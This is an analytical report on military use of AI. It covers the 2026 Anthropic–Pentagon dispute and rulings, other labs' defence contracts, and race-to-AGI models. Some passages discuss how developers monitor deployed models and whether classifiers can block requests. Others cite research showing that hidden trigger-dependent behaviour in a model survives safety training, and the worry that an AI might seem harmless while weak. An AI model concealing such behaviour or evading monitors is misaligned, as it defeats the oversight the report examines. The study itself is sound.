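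The dates are less helpful for explaining Google's later retreat from openness. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next month Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2023, according to The Washington Post, Google's head of AI told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. The timing fits either event as the cause, but a rule that puts products before papers is much easier to explain as a response to a commercial rival.

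Research on other industries also makes a commercial explanation plausible. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) describes a common view that decisions to publish result from bargaining between companies and their scientists. Scientists want to publish to advance their careers and because they value contributing to science, while companies worry about helping competitors. After ChatGPT, a useful result was worth more if kept secret, so companies had a stronger reason to refuse to let scientists publish.

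*The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) describes the Cold War as a period of open research, even though military money was flowing into universities. Business research, by contrast, had to be confidential because companies needed to reach the market first. This is a broad description, not a measurement, and it leaves out the secret weapons work of the same years. Still, it fits the 2020 survey, where the type of institution predicted open code better than military ties did.

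The timing makes it unlikely that defence contracts started the leading companies' retreat from openness, but the contracts could still have since made them more secretive. A company might now leave a weakness found in testing out of a public report because the military version of the model shares it, and no outsider would know. A researcher could test for this effect by scoring each company's model reports for openness before and after its first defence award, then comparing the change with that at companies without one.

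Anthropic lost its military work in 2026, so if the contracts had been making it more secretive, its later reports should contain more of the information it used to leave out. Even a clear increase would be only suggestive, because a single company could change its reports for many other reasons.

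## Checking safety practice when the customer is a military

Safety practice means the research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and published reports a project uses to prevent harm from its AI. Openness is a poor substitute for it, because a team can publish all its code and never test it for dangerous behaviour. Safety practice is harder to check when the customer is a military, because the testing and monitoring may happen inside the military's own systems, where even the developer can't observe them.

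### What the 2020 survey recorded about safety

Besides military ties and open code, Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded how far each of the 72 AGI projects they studied engaged with safety. They counted a project as engaged if it was trying to make its own AGI safe or stated support for other work on AGI safety. Most projects were not engaged, meaning that they openly dismissed safety concerns or had no public activity on them.

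This rule measures a project's statements more than its practice. A project could qualify with one sentence of support on its website, while a team that tests its software carefully but never mentions AGI risk would not.

The survey found a cluster of academic projects with intellectual goals and no activity on safety. Many of them have money from military research agencies such as DARPA. The nine projects with known military ties suggest a simpler explanation than military funders discouraging safety work.

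| Project | Host | What it mainly studies | Well-known work on AI safety or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | American university | Human memory and learning | Unspecified |
| China Brain Project | Chinese state academy | Brain science, brain disease and brain-inspired computing | Unspecified |
| CLARION | American university | Human reasoning and motivation | Unspecified |
| Cyc | American company | Common-sense knowledge | Unspecified |
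| Leabra | American university | How the brain learns | Unspecified |
| LIDA | American university | Attention and consciousness | Its leader, Stan Franklin, co-wrote a 2010 model of moral decision-making |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese state academy | Computing modelled on the brain | Yi Zeng, one of its leaders, helped write the 2019 Beijing AI Principles |
| Sigma | American university | A unified model of the mind | Unspecified |
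| Soar | American university and spin-off company | General problem-solving | Unspecified |

People who study human memory seldom write about AI catastrophes, and journal editors and grant committees don't expect them to. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that academic projects in general had done relatively little on safety, as in 2017. These teams would therefore be likely to engage little with safety even without military money.

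A fair test would compare academic projects that have military ties with academic projects that don't, but the survey had only six with ties and nine without. If one of the six and five of the nine engaged with safety, the gap would be weak evidence that military ties matter, because chance alone would leave the military-linked group with one or none about one time in six.

The safety codes also concern AGI, which none of these projects had built. They don't cover whether the Navy's job-assignment system treated sailors fairly or whether Cyc's terrorism analysis pointed to innocent people. Assessing a model that a military already uses requires different questions.

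### Six questions about a model in military use

| Question | What to look for | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What does the usage policy forbid? | The public policy, any exceptions for governments, and the contract | Assuming that the public policy applies to the military |
| Is there a special version? | Its name, its date and how it differs from the public model | Assuming that both versions behave alike |
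| What does the model refuse? | Refusals of permitted requests and of forbidden ones, counted separately | Treating fewer refusals as always bad, or always good |
| Who tested the version in use? | The tester, the version and the results | Citing tests of another version |
| Who monitors its use? | Who can read the requests, and who can block them | Counting a monitor whose results the developer can't see |
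| What has anyone published? | Contract terms, test results and reports of incidents | Taking silence as proof that no testing took place |

Each answer needs a date and a source. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put sworn statements and private emails on the public record, so the answers for Anthropic are unusually full.

### Anthropic's agreement and the two uses it refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's security agency cleared it to support top secret work. In July 2025 the company received its two-year prototype agreement.

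The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing use "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that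 existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

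Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

The negotiators may have been close to a deal. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, relies partly on unnamed private sources and reports that the last obstacle was the Pentagon's wish to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The court record supports the broader point that a deal was close, since Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

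### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws that allow the government to exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system.

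The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. The same summary reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Anthropic did fit the definition of a risk. The summary probably omits a "not", because that argument would support the majority.

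The difference between the two laws only partly explains the split. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the majority in Washington rejected the same accusation, as Reuters reported.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that if the ruling stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, but three cases are a small sample for a forecast.

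For now, the designation that the Washington court upheld excludes Anthropic from military contracts, and the Pentagon has stopped using its products. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so neither ruling should count as evidence about the model's safety.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

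OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. Talks had begun only two days earlier, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted this was too fast, according to thezvi. OpenAI (2026) named three red lines: its technology must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons systems or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" scheme.

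OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that these limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. The models run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone. OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack" (the training, filters and checks around a model), and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* adds that OpenAI will not supply "guardrails-off" models and will run classifiers (programs that sort requests) to check that nobody crosses the red lines.

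The contract clauses that OpenAI has released prohibit less than its red lines do. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, and its main directive on the subject requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. Thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions are against this reading, though the clause cites the directive by date.

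After criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking using personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, called the new wording an improvement but showed how a government lawyer could get around it. In intelligence law, "surveillance" mainly means intercepting communications, so searching purchased location records for everyone who visited a certain mosque might not count. A single search might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" either, since both words suggest ongoing activity.

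Applying the six questions to both companies gives the following answers.

| Question | Anthropic's Claude Gov, up to February 2026 | OpenAI's agreement, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons |
| Special version | Yes | Yes, but none with "guardrails off", according to OpenAI |
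| Refusals | Fewer than the public model when handling classified material | Disputed: OpenAI denies accepting "minimal refusal rates" |
| Testing | The Pentagon and cloud companies, without Anthropic's supervision | Unspecified |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared engineers |
| Publication | Facts disclosed in court | Selected clauses, and redacted papers released after a lawsuit |

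Anthropic's two limits would have applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI's limits mostly follow the law, and the company relies on its technical controls for anything further. How the two compare therefore depends on whether OpenAI may block a lawful request that crosses a red line. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack, but thezvi notes that others doubt the Pentagon would accept such refusals.

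Much less is public about Google and xAI. The Pentagon described its May 2026 agreements as covering "lawful operational use", and Hegseth's January order applies to all AI contracts, so both companies probably accepted that standard. xAI's July 2025 announcement of its government products offered custom models for national security and help from engineers with security clearances. Its general usage policy requires users to obey the law and not harm others, which is hard to apply to an army. Google's published principles refer to human oversight and international law, but don't set out what its military contracts forbid. For both companies, the answers on refusals, testing and monitoring should remain "unspecified".

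### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon mainly argues that the law should decide how soldiers use a tool, because voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier wrote its own rules, a commander would also have to remember what each one forbids. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Such calls would be unworkable during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

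The Pentagon also denies wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This denial fits an objection in principle to a supplier's veto better than it fits the claim that these two bans would have endangered operations.

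Anthropic's argument starts from what a developer learns by watching its model fail in many situations. Amodei presented the limits as warnings about those failures, not as advice on how to fight. The company also said it would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree. A seller that declines certain work and offers to leave has much less power than one that insists on staying and giving orders.

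That answer is weaker if the customer has no other supplier. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model. When one company supplies the only model on classified networks, its terms become the military's rules in practice. Now that several companies supply models for those networks, one company's refusal limits the Pentagon far less.

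Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic on surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (ACLU and CDT, 2026) told the Washington court that existing law was inadequate for AI tools applied to the government's very large collections of personal data. Carson makes a similar point about data that agencies buy. An analyst could once read only a small part of it, but a language model can work through all of it, so a practice may stay legal while its effect on privacy changes completely.

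The two limits need to be decided in different ways. Whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon is partly a technical question, and good tests could show that a ban had become unnecessary. Lawmakers have to decide how much the government should know about its citizens, because no test can settle that, and a company's ban is at best a stopgap until they do. The Pentagon's case is therefore stronger on who should make the final decision than on whether current law is adequate.

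### Google, from Maven to Gemini

A company can change its limits on military work without publicly breaking with the military, as Google did. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. That June, after deciding not to renew the contract, Google published AI principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

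The promise in Google's principles was narrower than many people remember. It might not have ruled out Maven itself, because software that labels objects in drone footage for a human analyst isn't clearly a weapon. It also allowed Google to take a share of the Pentagon's cloud computing contract later.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by pointing to global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI development. Finding a weapons project used to be enough for an outsider to show that Google had broken its word. The outsider would now also have to show that the oversight was inappropriate, which is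 a matter of judgement and probably depends on secret facts.

The Pentagon awarded Google its AI contract five months later. The new principles removed an obstacle to military work, but the order of events doesn't show that Google changed them to get the contract. OpenAI and Meta had already loosened their own rules on military use in 2024.

Some Google staff still object. In March 2026, Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But the 2018 protests didn't end Maven, which other contractors continued, and Anthropic's exclusion didn't remove AI from Maven. One company's refusal seems to affect who does the work more than whether it gets done.

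### What a developer can see on a classified network

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that gave each request a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

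Anthropic's two bans were therefore only written promises. If an officer had broken one, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from the Pentagon, a partner or the news. Thezvi's account, written months before the ruling, says that Anthropic's engineers could monitor requests and that its filters could block them. The court record is the better source, because it relies on sworn evidence that the government didn't contradict.

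An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. Asked about it in June 2026, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, which did not forbid AI from helping humans choose targets. His answer doesn't establish whether Claude was involved, but it does confirm that Anthropic was in no position to find out for itself.

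Asking questions can also be risky for a supplier. An Anthropic executive once commented to a military software company about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode in his memo recommending the designation. Other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask.

OpenAI's arrangement should allow it to see more, if it works as described. Its engineers hold clearances, and its classifiers run alongside the model. But cleared staff can't tell the public, or most of their colleagues, what they learn. To judge the arrangement, an outsider would need to know who reads the classifiers' results, whether they can block a request and how often they have done so. OpenAI could probably publish a yearly total of blocked requests without revealing any operation.

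### Limits on use and the safety of the model

Banning certain uses doesn't make a model reliable in the permitted ones. An intelligence analyst could follow every rule in Anthropic's policy and still receive an invented fact about a target. A very accurate model could also work very well for unlawful surveillance. An assessment should therefore record limits on use separately from evidence about how the model behaves.

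Refusals belong partly to each, which is why people argue about them so easily. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Specialists in infectious disease need to ask about dangerous germs, but a model built for the public should handle some of those questions cautiously. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and in that case fewer refusals were an improvement.

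"Minimal refusal rates" could mean that a model refuses few of the requests a contract permits, or that it also accepts most of those the contract forbids. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 permitted requests and 1,000 forbidden ones, and it refuses 80 of the permitted requests and 950 of the forbidden ones. If it refuses 10 permitted requests and 940 forbidden ones after retraining, it has become much more useful and still refuses nearly as many forbidden requests. If it refuses 10 permitted requests and only 200 forbidden ones, the developer has removed most of the safeguard.

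The contract also affects what counts as an error. If it allows all lawful uses, a model's refusal to analyse purchased data about Americans might be a fault for the supplier to correct, whereas the same refusal could have been correct under Anthropic's old policy. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the tester also publishes which requests the model should have refused.

### Tests of the military versions

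Published tests mostly describe the commercial models. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others and refused less when dealing with classified information. It gave no results. OpenAI's system cards likewise cover the models it offers to the public. These reports are useful evidence about the original model, but retraining can change a model's behavior, so they can't replace tests of the military version.

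The court order shows that the Pentagon's version of Claude is tested before officials approve a new model for operations. The Pentagon and the cloud companies check the model's security and evaluate it independently, giving it requests that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. That independence is valuable because a company has an interest in its own model passing, but outsiders can't see the results.

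These tests also bear on the Pentagon's fear that a model might fail during an operation. They should reveal common refusals before any soldier depends on the model, but they are less likely to find rare or deliberately hidden behaviour. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model trained to misbehave only when it saw a certain trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. That makes the Pentagon's concern reasonable in general, but it gives no reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

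The Pentagon's public comparisons of its new suppliers don't provide the missing information. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster". Neither remark shows how often any of the three models misidentifies a target, though a faster model may well be useful in a war.

### Has defence work improved testing or security?

Some evidence suggests that it has, mostly on security. To do classified work, Anthropic had to pass the 18-month vetting, and Claude had to meet the government's strictest cloud security standards for unclassified data. Such checks may make it harder for spies to steal a model, but they cover people, buildings and computer systems and don't test whether the model gives safe answers. No published comparison shows whether theft or intrusion became less likely as a result.

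The clearest benefit to the public came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. It worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests, and used it on ordinary Claude conversations. A private company could hardly have built it alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise dangerous questions is secret.

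The dispute put this kind of cooperation at risk. After Trump's order in February 2026, the same agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders, though it is unclear whether they affected the classifier. But some security work with the government continued after Anthropic lost the defence contract. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, before offering it outside the company, and later gave government partners access to it. News reports cited in the court order said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

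## Weighing whether military involvement makes advanced AI safer

The debate about military involvement is mostly about AI that is much more capable than today's models and could do far more harm. Opponents fear that states will race each other, hide their work and accept risks that the public would not. Supporters reply that armed forces can protect models from spies, know how to test dangerous equipment and answer to elected governments. There is little direct evidence on either side, so both arguments rest largely on assumptions.

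### Why rivalry between states might reward haste

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discussed how far the history of nuclear weapons can guide policy on AI that designs its own successors. Some writers had called for regulation to slow such AI down, and others had replied that competition between countries would defeat the regulation. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why competition might also make countries reckless.

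A state that got such AI a few months early could use it to speed up its own research. By the time its rivals reached the same point, it might be several generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy safely. Each state has a reason to take more risk than is good for the world, because the winner would keep most of the benefits while an accident could kill everyone. The state that worries least about accidents is therefore the most likely to lead. For example, a state could give its AI more computing power so that it works faster or runs in more copies, but people could then no longer supervise it in detail.

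The argument assumes that safety takes time and that a short lead is very valuable. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the second premise in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys and unpredictable movements and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, winning is less valuable and states have less reason to hurry. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could still start a race.

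Competitive pressure is a weaker argument against ordinary defence contracts. AI companies already compete for customers, and Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that this competition is making them cut corners on safety. Selling the Pentagon an AI office assistant adds little to that pressure. A secret programme to reach AGI before China would add much more, because officials could see any delay as a threat to the country.

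### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

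A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others are doing, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race when *µ* is large, and risk-taking does when it is small.

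Suppose that there are two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, that *µ* is 2, and that *e* is 1. The result depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. This comes to 2/2, or complete safety. The stronger team wins by 0.5 to 0.1, with no risk of disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability, so 0.75 and 0.55. The stronger team wins by 0.75 to 0.55, with a 25% risk of disaster.
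- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team would drop almost all its precautions if that let it win, which would bring its score close to 1.1. To stay ahead, the stronger team can afford a safety level of only 0.4, which is its lead divided by *e*. It wins with a 60% risk of disaster.

These risks are for one pair of capabilities. Averaging over all possible capabilities, with *µ* still at 2, the formulas give the following risks.

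| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater hostility never lowers the risk, and extra teams do not lower it in these examples. However, an extra team can make the race slightly safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take chances and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, so comparing rows is more useful than relying on any single figure.

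### When knowing more is dangerous

Learning that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. But more knowledge doesn't always increase the risk. If two teams have a hostility of 0.5 and *µ* is also only 0.5, the risk is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when both know everything. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows any capability, including its own.

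Military secrecy could lower the risk or raise it, depending on how it affects hostility between teams. A team working in secret still knows its own capability, so secrecy can at best move a race from the last column of the table to the one before it. For two very hostile teams, that reduces the risk from 42% to 33%. But if secrecy also bred distrust and raised hostility from 0.5 to 1, the risk would increase from 23% to 33%.

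The result also applies only to knowledge of capabilities. A team can publish its safety methods without revealing how close it is to AGI. The model omits shared code and outside reviewers who might find faults in a team's precautions, so it can't show whether openness in general is good or bad.

It also leaves out the risk of war. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the 2025 collection, fears that states will spend a long period unsure what their rivals' AI can do, and will misjudge each other. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. They are partly discussing different disasters, since openness about capabilities could make war through miscalculation less likely but rushed, unsafe AI more likely. The collection's editors add that competition may make states less willing to be transparent.

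### Which kinds of openness help

Bostrom (2017) explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* why the closer race he expects from open code would be dangerous. A team might need six more months to install a control system after finishing the rest of its AI, or the safe version might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A team with a long lead could accept the delay or the slower speed, but a team with rivals a month behind would lose its lead. In the race model, sharing code would be like lowering *µ*, because it reduces the differences in capability between teams.

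Outside review is the main safety benefit of openness, and losing it is the most serious drawback of military secrecy. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because feedback on its abilities is more objective. Outsiders who don't share those illusions should therefore help safety work more than they help the race to build advanced AI.

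Supporters of military projects could reply that governments can give security clearances to outside experts. This would preserve some of the benefit of outside scrutiny if the experts had no stake in the project and reported to someone who could stop it. But there would be few such experts, and officials would choose them.

Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately. The last column below is an inference from the restrictions that usually come with defence work.

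| What a project could share | Bostrom's view | What a secret military project would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else | Share general methods but withhold results for its own systems |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Publish broad principles and keep the plans secret |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: helps society prepare but may intensify the race | Keep them secret |
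| Science and code | Good in the near term, risky close to very advanced AI | Publish basic research and withhold the rest |

Military secrecy would prevent the release of the code that Bostrom worries about, but also of much of the safety information he wants shared. A project could keep the early benefits of openness by starting open and closing later. But Bostrom accepts that if a developer can reverse its openness policy, the policy doesn't guarantee that the developer will share the benefits of advanced AI.

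Ben Goertzel distrusts large corporations and would rather have a broad community build AGI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) describes the fear of concentrated power as widespread and justified. A military project should worry someone with this fear even more than a corporate one would, since the organisation in control would already have weapons.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. He and Goertzel disagree mainly about whether the greater danger is that one group will control AI or that, with many groups building it, one will be careless. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) adds the objection that open release would make any guardrails effectively disappear once AGI was widely available.

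### Do armed forces raise or lower safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race is weakening the limits on acceptable risk. They mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organisations. They say the armed forces already had strict standards, and developers are replacing them with vaguer ones so that the military will adopt AI faster.

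The strict tradition comes partly from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr separated measuring a risk, a job for engineers, from deciding how much risk to accept, a job for society. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Engineers also limit how often a protective system may fail. The strictest of four common levels allows at most one failure per 10,000 times the system is needed. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure.

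Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies test models for general use, by giving them puzzles and trying to provoke harmful answers, rather than for a specific use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. A good score on general tests doesn't show that a model can safely help select targets.

This history supports military involvement only if the military applies its own standards to AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that it does. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models, also focused on general capabilities. It ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". An outsider can check a military project by asking whether officials named a specific use, set a maximum failure rate before testing began, and let someone other than the developer run the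 trials.

Even traditional trials predict later failures only if the system behaves in use as it did in testing. Shulman and Armstrong warn that an AI could seem harmless while weak and cause great harm once powerful. Khlaaf and Myers West regard many claims about AI systems' intentions as speculative, but the experiments with trigger-dependent models show that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. A military laboratory would need to look for such behaviour as well as count ordinary failures.

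### Protecting a model from theft

Theft of model weights could undo a careful developer's work, because the thief could remove the safeguards and would catch up in the race. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. This is probably the best argument for some military involvement, since intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign spies work.

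Anthropic's briefings to officials after it lost its defence work suggest that a company can get help with security without selling its model to the military. Military use can also create new weaknesses. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that commercial and military models aren't fully separate, so an attacker who finds a flaw in a public model may be able to exploit the same flaw in a military one.

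Military control doesn't guarantee secrecy either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. A four-year lead might still be very valuable in a race to AGI, but a thief could copy a finished AI model, whereas the Soviet Union had to build its own bomb.

### What happens to research exchange

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) predict that governments will start to treat AI research as defence research if autonomous weapons become central to national defence. They expect limits on visas, publications and foreign collaboration, and note that the United States had already barred some Chinese researchers. They also recall Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who went on to lead China's rocket programme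 after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

They think such limits would do little to stop the weapons from spreading. The maker of one advanced military drone listed a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls on chips began at 4,800 trillion. The expertise and much of the code are already public.

The university rules of 2025 and 2026 partly confirm this forecast, although the 1985 directive on fundamental research still protects most open science. A laboratory could not avoid these limits by refusing military money, because governments impose them on a whole field they consider strategic. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that universities and companies state publicly how far their military and civilian research may overlap. That would make individual military ties easier to judge, even if it didn't change government policy.

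### What AI researchers have said

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports one of the few surveys to ask whether the type of developer affects the danger from advanced AI. The survey covered 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were in academia, including six doctoral students, and most of the rest worked at companies or independent research organisations. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

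The respondents imagined the first AGI that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. They then estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if its developer was an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the results, reports that four people put the probability above 60% whoever the developer was. Only four gave the same estimate for all three developers. The rest thought the developer mattered but disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some respondents feared the AGI itself and others feared the people who would control it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

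The survey is therefore evidence of disagreement, not of a majority for or against military development. The sample was small, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that attendees of such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the survey, also advocated open development, though the published results don't favour that view.

Newer surveys cover military work but not this question. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who had little trust in national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. Most opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. CSET's later survey of American AI professionals found that most were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate the contracts of 2025 and the dispute over Anthropic,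 so opinion may have changed.

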